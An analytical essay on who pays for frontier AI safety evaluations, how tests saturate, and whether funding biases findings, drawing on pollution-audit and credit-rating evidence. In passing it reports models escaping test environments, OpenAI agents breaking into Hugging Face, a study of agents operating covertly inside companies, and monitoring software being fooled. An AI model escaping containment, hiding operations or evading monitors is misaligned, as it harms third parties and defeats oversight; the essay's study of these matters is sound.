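Cyber suites have recently become outdated quickly. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its main hacking suite, which take a person up to 12 hours, even with a small token budget. The suite could therefore no longer show where these models would start to fail. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that agents built by Armadin, a company that red-teams AI, had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin's co-founder David Slater thought the field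 was still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

A replacement suite needs challenges that current models can't yet solve. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 older single-skill challenges at least once. On FrontierCyber, a newer suite that uses real software and hardware, it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. FrontierCyber can still measure progress, but the score on its easy challenges has already risen from the 14% that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved.

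A rough formula gives the life of a suite:

useful life = doubling time × log₂(longest task ÷ longest task models can now do)

AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a test suite whose longest task is eight times as long as current models can manage would last about 14 months. To last 28 months, it would need tasks 64 times as long as current models can manage. These estimates are probably too long, because AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with larger token budgets, which would cut the 14 months to about nine.

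Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. A task eight times as long as the current 14 hours would take an expert 112 hours, or almost three weeks of work. Paying three experts to attempt it, at an assumed $150 an hour, would cost about $50,000. A developer or institute that wants to track the strongest models therefore needs an ongoing budget for new tests, because a single grant to build a benchmark won't cover them for long.

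### Keeping the test contained

In several incidents in 2026, including those at OpenAI and AISI, models under test reached computer systems outside their test environments. Evaluators now have to spend more on containing models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives one of the few published figures for the cost of monitoring. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, though this varied considerably between workloads. At that rate, monitoring would add $100,000 to the $500,000 evaluation in the example above. OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. An outside evaluator running its own monitoring would need another source of funding.

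The delays may have been a bigger burden for OpenAI than the computing. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and in mid-August many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the company imposed its strictest controls. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, so much of the freed capacity went to other work. The 59.2% drop covers research as well as testing, and nobody has published a figure for evaluations alone.

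AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in August. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that the institute could resume most testing by the start of October, once it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs live and redesigned the evaluations. Several of its teams worked on these changes with the National Cyber Security Centre. So the largest public institute went well over a month without running the tests most relevant to the abilities that had caused the alarm.

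Smaller evaluators will find these precautions hard to match. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, tells organisations to work out in advance how a model could misuse its tools and access, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely on prompts or a model's own safeguards. Most of this is a fixed cost, but human oversight has to be paid for as long as the test runs. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time staff (168 hours a week divided by 40), which would be a fifth or more of the staff at an organisation the size of Apollo Research. Automated monitoring reduces the need for people on duty, although OpenAI still expects its staff to stop a run if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

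### Days instead of weeks

Money helps evaluators only if they have enough time with the model. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that developers were giving them days before a release instead of the weeks they once had. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers. They soon hit the developer's usage limit and could not finish large evaluations before the release.

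At five million tokens per attempt, the example suite needs 5 billion tokens in total. With an assumed limit of one million tokens a minute, that takes three and a half days, or more than ten days each if three organisations share the connection equally. At 50 million tokens per attempt, one organisation using the whole connection would need about 35 days, so an evaluator with only five days could not run the larger test, whatever its budget.

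Running everything in parallel would help only if the developer raised the limit. A median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a three-day window is too short for two such runs in a row. Human studies are even harder to fit in. The eight-week Active Site trial would not have fit in any of these windows.

Access can also disappear. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test. AISI was testing OpenAI's models again by November, but an institute can't plan staff and computing efficiently when access comes and goes.

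Evaluators have found some ways to cut costs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces software that ends a test once the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it avoided between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. Similar savings would cut the $500,000 evaluation to between $15,000 and $215,000. But the trials used mathematics, science and writing tests. Long cyber tests often have few runs, and AISI acknowledges that the saving may be smaller when few runs are planned.

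Another method keeps only tasks of medium difficulty, which 30% to 70% of past attempts have solved. Hugging Face reports that this makes tests of AI agents two to three and a half times smaller while keeping the ranking of models much the same. The method is better suited to ranking models than to testing their safety, because it removes tasks that no earlier model could do, and a safety evaluator may be looking for the first success on one of those tasks.

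Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure falls at first as larger budgets turn failures into successes, then rises as the extra money goes to attempts that would fail anyway. Its lowest point is a reasonable estimate of what a cost-conscious criminal would pay. A government seeking a particular result might spend far more, so an evaluator worried about state attackers should also test larger budgets.

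### Testing during training

Some evaluators want outside testing to begin while a model is still in training. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued after the July incident that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a badly behaved model could do damage during training or internal tests. Barnett and Thiergart had made a similar point in 2024, adding that if a developer tests too rarely, a model could pass one evaluation and become dangerous before the next.

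The cost depends on the number of checkpoints, the saved versions of a model that developers keep during training:

number of checkpoints = log(total growth) ÷ log(growth allowed between tests)

Suppose a training run increases effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) 16-fold, and testing each checkpoint costs $500,000. If evaluators trust each result until effective compute has grown fourfold, they need to test two checkpoints, which costs $1 million. If they trust each result only until effective compute has grown 20%, they need to test 16 checkpoints, which costs $8 million.

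OpenAI has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, so $8 million is a small sum for it, and delay would matter more. Pausing training for two weeks at each of the 16 checkpoints would add 32 weeks. If training continued during the tests instead, the results would describe an earlier version of the model.

A cheaper plan would run a $5,000 screening test at all 16 checkpoints and the full evaluation at two, for $1.08 million. This is the most practical version of the proposal, and it resembles the tiered testing AISI already uses before release. But it works only if the screening test detects a warning sign before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such signs always come first, and a sudden improvement between full evaluations could go unnoticed.

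Continuous monitoring fills some of the gap. OpenAI now requires it during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring can catch a model doing something harmful, but it doesn't show what the model could do if a skilled attacker asked for its help.

### What gets dropped first

Repeated runs are the easiest thing to cut, because the published score looks the same with fewer of them. In its hacking tests, AISI averaged results over ten runs for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five for GPT-5 and later models. Cost is one plausible reason. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 65% with ten attempts and 41% with five. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, the chances are about 10% and 5%. Token budgets are just as easy to trim, and in March 2026 AISI found that evaluators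 did not consistently report the limits they used. Without those limits, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a small token budget.

Evaluators will probably cut back next on expensive domains, and may end up learning most about the risks that are cheapest to measure. A cyber test can be ready to run on the day access begins, while a laboratory trial needs participants and months of preparation. When time is short, biology testing is likely to shrink to question sets and a few days with experts, which provide poor evidence about what a novice could do in a laboratory.

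Skipping evaluations of minor releases is easier to defend. In its first year, AISI concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the state of the art. But a minor release may offer the same ability at a much lower price, or improve just one dangerous skill. Several small improvements can also add up to a large one without any single release triggering a full evaluation. Running a cheap screen on every release and comparing the results with those of the last fully tested model would catch much of this change.

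Outside evaluators can seldom test internal-only models, since their access usually begins shortly before a public release. Developers can test these models themselves, but without a launch date they have less reason to finish testing. OpenAI judged on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical hacking ability, weeks before any customer could use it. Until that summer, the company had not monitored all of its internal training and use of models with tools.

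## Who pays evaluators today

An evaluator's funding source partly determines what it cuts first. Developers pay their own testing teams, hire some outside firms, and give many outside testers free use of their models. Philanthropists fund non-profit evaluators, and venture capitalists have begun to fund commercial ones. Governments also contribute, mainly through their own institutes.

### Who bears the cost

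The organisation that pays for an evaluation may not be the one that ends up poorer. Economists call the final division of a cost its incidence. Suppose a developer spends E on evaluating a model. Its profit is:

profit = (p − c) × q − E

Here p is the price of a unit of use, c is the cost of supplying it, and q is the amount customers buy, which falls as p rises. The cost of the evaluation, E, is the same whatever the developer charges, so the most profitable price is the same with or without the evaluation. A developer already charging that price can't recover E by raising it, so its investors bear the cost. A developer that has kept prices low to win customers can raise them to recover at least part of E. Customers may also pay in the long run if the cost of testing keeps competitors out of the market.

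A cost that grows with use, such as checking every customer's request, raises marginal cost and normally pushes up the price. If OpenAI keeps its promise not to charge customers for its new monitoring, either its investors pay or its other projects get less computing power.

Donors can save a developer money without giving it any. Suppose an evaluation requires $300,000 of staff time and tokens with a list price of $200,000. Supplying those tokens costs the developer 30% of the list price, or $60,000. If the developer hires an evaluator and provides the tokens, it spends $360,000. If a donor-funded charity does the same work with free tokens from the developer, donors pay $300,000 and the developer spends only $60,000.

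The donors have subsidised the developer only if it would have bought the test without them, in which case they have saved it $300,000. If it would have skipped the test, they have paid for information that nobody would otherwise have had.

The 30% figure is an assumption that makes sense only when the developer has spare computing capacity. If it is short of chips, free tokens displace paying customers and could cost it close to the full $200,000.

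### Developers' own teams

Spending on in-house testing is the hardest to measure because it is mixed in with a developer's general payroll and computing. A team of 30, at an assumed $500,000 each for pay and overheads, would cost $15 million a year, not including the cost of running the tests.

Some of this work would be very hard to buy elsewhere. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to find out whether a malicious user could do the same. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure or expertise for such experiments. It therefore asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed its training process in response.

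Reviewing an experiment instead of running it again is a sensible way to save money, since it costs much less. But the reviewers depended on data OpenAI had produced, so they could find flaws in the method more easily than dangers OpenAI had missed.

### Commercial evaluators

OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors and that some decline. It pays in cash, subsidised use of its models, or both, and payment never depends on the results. It names METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Irregular among the organisations whose tests it has used, but doesn't say which of them it paid or how much.

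The contract excerpts that OpenAI published help explain why so few evaluators' prices are public. They require the assessor to keep the terms of the agreement confidential, which would normally include the fee.

The evidence about Anthropic's payments comes from sources other than Anthropic. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular to test how people might misuse their models for cyberattacks or fraud. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, lists a small pilot for a new benchmark among its work with Anthropic in 2024. Neither source gives a price.

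Irregular has the most openly commercial model. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* put its annual revenue in the "millions". If revenue was $5 million, the funding would equal 16 years of it. The investors presumably expect a much larger market for the defensive systems Irregular is building. For now, their money can cover costs that testing fees don't, so a developer may be paying less than the full cost of the work. OpenAI still counted Irregular among its external cybersecurity testers in 2026.

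Apollo Research began with philanthropic money but has mostly moved to charging the organisations it works for. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,178,700 for its general support, following an earlier grant in June 2023. By November 2025, Apollo was generally asking the organisations it worked for to pay a fair market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid the way their counterparts in established industries are, at least until the field has a better mechanism. Apollo refuses fees that depend on what it finds, as well as grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

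In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legally stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y backed a separate product team, whose first tools monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's research and governance work. The new company bought intellectual property from the old non-profit at a price based on an outside valuation. Without that payment, investors would have received for free something that donors had helped to create.

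Epoch AI is funded by both grants and fees. It evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and built FrontierMath for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Funders* states that the group aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise its partners. Epoch spends any profit mainly on public research. A developer that pays Epoch more than a job costs is therefore helping to fund that research, whereas the usual worry is that donors subsidise developers.

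### Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest donors. It gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, and its listed grants to Epoch since 2022 total about $47.8 million. That is roughly 96% of Epoch's published list of large donations by value, excluding one gift with no stated amount (both totals are inferred). Only part of this funding pays for evaluations. For example, one $2.74 million grant supports a public tracker of data centres.

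FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, received more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The money covers research and efforts to expand the field, so it shouldn't all be counted as spending on evaluations.

Several evaluators share the same donors. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have all supported both Epoch and FAR.AI, and METR lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers. An evaluator that avoids depending on developers may instead depend on two or three foundations. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch would lose nearly all of its large donations.

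Donors also influence who builds evaluations and what they test. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy held for-profit applicants to a higher standard. For new benchmarks, it invited only tests of AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision), so a simple set of biology questions would not have qualified. It was particularly interested in automated AI research, cyberattacks, performance in unfamiliar competitive settings, and ways a model might undermine human oversight.

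This was a reasonable choice, since many question sets were already close to saturation. However, the longest of these grants could run past the point where the hacking suite it funded was still useful. Open Philanthropy also warned that tighter security would make it harder for outsiders to access models, and invited proposals for technical systems and procedures to keep that access open.

### METR's donations and free tokens

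METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and is funded mainly by donations. Its first large institutional gift came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR also acknowledges support from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Pew and Packard, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. AISI is also a funder. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI, on assessing the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

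METR can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. In an earlier, undated appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current rule is stricter and probably costs METR money, because some of these employees are wealthy and care about AI safety.

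METR says in *Why donate?* that independent funding has let it pursue the research it thinks most promising. Its work between March and June 2026 makes this plausible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents could begin operating inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't hide a large operation from an active investigation. Any one of these developers would have had little reason to commission a study of the other three. METR also released its software for running evaluations at very large scale, which at least one government unit can now use without paying to build its own.

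If METR's account of its costs is right, most of the donors' money has to go on staff. Developers' arguments that their models are safe are becoming more complicated and depend on details of training and safeguards. METR says it needs researchers at the forefront of AI safety to judge these arguments, and such researchers could work for the developers instead. It has to compete for them on pay, so the amount it raises limits how many it can hire. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top developers.

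One case in METR's progress report supports the argument. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic tested the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. Finding ways to do this required someone who understood such systems well. The argument is weaker for standard tests, which a less specialised engineer could run with existing software. Some good researchers will also accept lower pay for work they think is important. METR may already rely on this, since a competitive base salary doesn't match the shares that developers can offer.

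When developers raise salaries, they also raise the cost of evaluating their models. If METR spent $500,000 a year on each of ten researchers, a 20% increase would add $1 million to its annual budget. Donors would have to provide that money even if METR did no additional work.

Free tokens are METR's other large source of support. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR doesn't count them as payment, but OpenAI lists API credits (prepaid use of its models) as one form of compensation for assessors. Under these different definitions, OpenAI could accurately say that it has compensated METR, even though METR can accurately say that OpenAI has never paid it.

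Apollo charges the companies it evaluates but refuses grants from them, whereas METR refuses fees but accepts free tokens, some of them for general research.

Evaluators can receive substantial support even when they take no fee. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits.

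The investigators had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long records of what individual agents had done. They gave much of the reading to other AI agents. The free credits come to about $300 per agent record, although some were spent on experiments. If all three people worked full-time for the four weeks between arrival and publication, at an assumed $200 an hour, their labour would have cost $96,000, about a quarter of the value of the credits. OpenAI also had to raise its usual limits on how fast they could use its models so that they could spend the credits in time.

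Credits are less useful than the same amount of cash because they work only on the models of the company that gives them. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. With $400,000 in cash, METR could have bought access to another company's model for the analysis or hired more people. Donors can fund computing directly, as Coefficient Giving did in July 2026 when it granted Epoch $600,000 for it.

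A theft in March 2026 gives another indication of scale. METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for publicly available models and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. That is roughly $29,000 a day (inferred). A developer that METR didn't name had provided the credits free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the figure is the credits' commercial value, not a direct financial loss. The developer bore the actual cost of the computing and perhaps some lost sales.

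This figure measures what the thieves took, so it can't show how much METR normally uses. But METR explained that its staff were so used to running large evaluations that the extra usage didn't stand out. An ordinary customer would probably have noticed the bill, but METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so it had no natural limit on spending. At the time, it also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

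METR has since added spending alerts, hired a head of security and begun planning for a full-time security engineer. An evaluator that receives free access to valuable models has to protect that access, and free tokens can't pay security salaries. A gift of tokens can therefore increase the amount of money it needs from donors.

### What the money leaves out

Free tokens make automated tests cheap for evaluators but save little on studies involving people. Even an unlimited supply would not have noticeably reduced the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial. Evaluators who depend on free tokens therefore have another reason to favour cyber tests.

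Developers pay commercial evaluators only for the tests they choose to order. If a developer doesn't want an outside evaluation, a commercial evaluator is unlikely to do one unpaid. Outsiders can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, but someone still has to pay for staff and computing, and the developer has little reason to do so once the model is public.

Nobody has settled who will pay for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which mentions METR as an example but does not say who would pay. If METR kept to its current rules, donors would have to pay its staff to work inside one of the world's richest AI companies, while Apollo would normally charge for the same service. Assuming $500,000 a year per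 person, a team of five would cost $2.5 million a year per developer, which is a small sum for Anthropic but a large one for most of the donors described above.

| Private payer | What the money buys | What remains unfunded |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, through their own teams | Testing during training and before release, including experiments that few outsiders have the infrastructure to run | Independent repetition of the most expensive experiments |
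| Developers, through fees | Tests they choose to commission from firms such as Irregular and Apollo Research, usually at undisclosed prices | Tests they don't want, and outside testing of models whose developers won't pay |
| Venture investors | Staff and products at commercial evaluators, including $80 million for Irregular | Public-interest testing that is unlikely to lead to a product |
| Philanthropists | Salaries, research and new benchmarks at non-profits, including $22.7 million for Epoch AI in October 2026 | Regular replacement of outdated tests once a grant ends, and frequent laboratory trials |
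| Developers, through free credits | Model use for outside evaluators, including about $400,000 for METR's investigation at OpenAI | Salaries, security, human participants, laboratory work and the use of other companies' models |

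## Whether the payer influences the findings

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when an honest finding could cost it money or something else it needs. The usual argument that developers' money biases evaluations goes like this:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator and pays it.
2. The evaluator wants the developer to hire it again.
3. Judging a model leaves the evaluator some discretion.
4. Therefore, the evaluator's findings lean towards what the developer would like to hear.

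The conclusion is about averages. It is compatible with some very harsh reports, and it doesn't require anyone to lie.

### Choice, repeat work and discretion

Developers don't pay much of the field. METR refuses fees from them, and Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, states in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it has never carried out a paid evaluation. OpenAI says that when it does pay evaluators, the fee never depends on the result. But a developer can still choose a more lenient evaluator the next year, so the power to choose probably matters more than the payment. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to keep companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

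The usual objection to the second premise is that evaluators sell credibility, and no single client is worth losing it for. People have defended credit rating agencies in the same way. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of those agencies, replies that several papers have found that ratings depend on who pays. A simple formula shows when reputation is enough to keep an evaluator honest:

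expected gain from leniency = k × V − d × L

Here V is the value of the client's future work, k is how much a lenient report raises the chance of getting it, d is the chance that someone exposes the leniency, and L is what the evaluator would then lose. Suppose V is $1.5 million, k is 20 percentage points, and L is $5 million. Leniency then earns the evaluator $300,000 on average, so honesty pays better only if the chance of exposure is above 6%. In AI testing that chance may well be lower, because few outsiders have the access needed to repeat a test.

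Evaluators have discretion even when software does the grading, such as by checking whether a model captured a flag, because they make many choices before the grading starts. One is the token budget, which made a large difference to AISI's results. An evaluator could please the developer without saying anything false by reporting only what a model did on a small budget. Deciding whether a set of scores puts a model over a threshold also requires human judgment.

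Even if all three premises are true, it may not be obvious which findings the developer would prefer. Curi notes that some current evaluations grew out of efforts to market new models, and a company may welcome a finding that its model is extremely capable. It will be less happy to learn that its safeguards are weak or that the model has crossed a threshold that would delay the release. Any bias is therefore more likely to appear in tests of safeguards and in judgments about thresholds than in raw capability scores.

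In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged METR's August 2026 account of the Hugging Face break-in far more revealing than OpenAI's own, even though METR depended on OpenAI for everything it saw. This harsh report is good evidence that a dependent evaluator can embarrass a developer, but weaker evidence of how dependent evaluators behave on average, since nobody knows what a fully independent team would have written or what confidential evaluations have left out. Measuring a bias requires comparing similar audits under different payment arrangements.

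### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best such comparison comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year. The rules already included safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence.

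These safeguards didn't work well. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in and around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

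- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the "back-checks".
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

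Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked some factories under the old system. Auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings there as meeting the legal standard. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, the auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine airborne matter), when 59% did. They reported nearly three-quarters of factories as just under the limit, when only 19% were.

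Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, a fall of about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from picking better auditors.

Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it was concentrated in the dirtiest factories, which were most at risk of the worst penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings that met the standard barely changed.

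Duflo and colleagues tested all four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this evidence isn't experimental. They also warn that the gains might shrink over time, for example if auditors began to collude with the people checking them. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

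### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and borrowers with better ratings pay less interest. In 1970, Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

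While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut issuers' interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved the issuer of a typical bond in the sample $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

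The rise in S&P's ratings to match Moody's doesn't by itself show that S&P had become less accurate, because its earlier ratings might have been too strict. But S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is stronger evidence that payment influenced the ratings, because a general correction for strictness would have raised the other bonds' ratings too.

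The bias was small compared with the one in Gujarat. A rating agency has a public reputation, and investors eventually learn which borrowers default. The factories' auditors faced less of both pressures.

Changing who pays may shift the bias rather than remove it. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that credit rating agencies inflate ratings to win business but denies that ending issuer payment alone would make ratings more accurate. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants who produced ratings for paying investors favoured ratings that suited those investors' positions. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

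### How far this applies to AI

A developer that picks its own evaluator has the same power as a factory owner in Gujarat, and a capability threshold creates the same temptation as a pollution limit. A finding that a model is close to the threshold but not over it sounds careful and has little consequence for the developer. In Gujarat, the false readings clustered just below the limit. A similar cluster of AI results would be a warning sign, though there are too few frontier models to detect one statistically.

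The size of the effect in Gujarat's pollution audits doesn't carry over to AI evaluations. The auditors were cheap, obscure and largely interchangeable, and some were probably not doing the work at all. Nobody has shown anything comparable among AI evaluators, who publish methods their peers can criticise and often care deeply about the risks they study. They look more like rating agencies than Gujarat's auditors, which suggests a smaller bias.

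Dangerous-capability evaluations are also harder to check than pollution measurements. A second technician with the same equipment can find out whether a factory's waste water is over the limit. A second evaluation team can show that the first team's estimate was too low by getting more out of the model, but a lower result may just mean that the second team was worse at eliciting the model's capabilities.

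Factories cut their pollution because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. More honest AI evaluations would likewise change developers' behaviour only if a bad result had consequences for them.

### Dependence on access

Evaluators paid by another source would still depend on the developer for access to the model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan attributed short testing windows and limited connections to the same problem. In the formula above, V for an unpaid evaluator is its future access, which may be worth more than any fee because the evaluator can't test unreleased models without it.

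METR's early work shows that an evaluator may get little access to a model and little freedom to report its findings. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* explains that METR's first pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic were under confidentiality agreements, and that METR had no right to disclose what it found. For GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model and never saw the final version. METR asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

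By August 2026 METR could publish a long and unflattering report, but OpenAI still controlled what the investigators examined. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, criticise the investigation as too narrow and too short. OpenAI let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although an internal team had noticed related activity in late May and the activity continued after 13 July. The investigators had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. They received much fuller data only near the end of their visit, and it greatly changed their view of what the agents had been trying to do.

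There may have been good reasons for some of these limits, as Jackson and Ford acknowledge, and OpenAI deserves credit for inviting anyone. The investigators were also open about the weaknesses of their work. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that relying on OpenAI's models could have weakened the analysis. The episode suggests that control over access distorts what evaluators can look at more than what they are willing to write. Readers can't know what the missing weeks of data would have shown, even if they allow for the disclosed limits.

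Developers have since offered evaluators more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access and would publish its own risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

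SE Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. This is true, but Anthropic would now have to do so publicly and explain why, so the arrangement does reduce the pressure on METR. It would not help much against quieter measures, such as replying slowly to a request for data.

### Donors, careers and shared beliefs

The same argument applies to philanthropy. Donors choose which evaluators to fund, and the evaluators, who want another grant, can choose what to test and how to describe it. Critics have focused on ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave threat.

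Critics make two charges. One is that donors who fear AI will reward alarming findings. The other is that evaluators are too close to the industry, which Bak-Coleman (2026) argues at length in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an inspector of oil companies with a similar history.

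In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. If some of that wealth is in company shares, a Transluce report that hurt Anthropic could also reduce those donors' wealth. Transluce publishes these figures and refuses money that would give a funder editorial control.

Personal ties have drawn more criticism than money. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable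 ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

People in the industry reply that the field is small and that former employees are well suited to judging frontier models. Expertise does matter, since someone without it could not have defeated Anthropic's monitoring, as METR's researcher did. But evaluators can hire people from developers for their expertise without letting them assess a company they have just left or hope to join.

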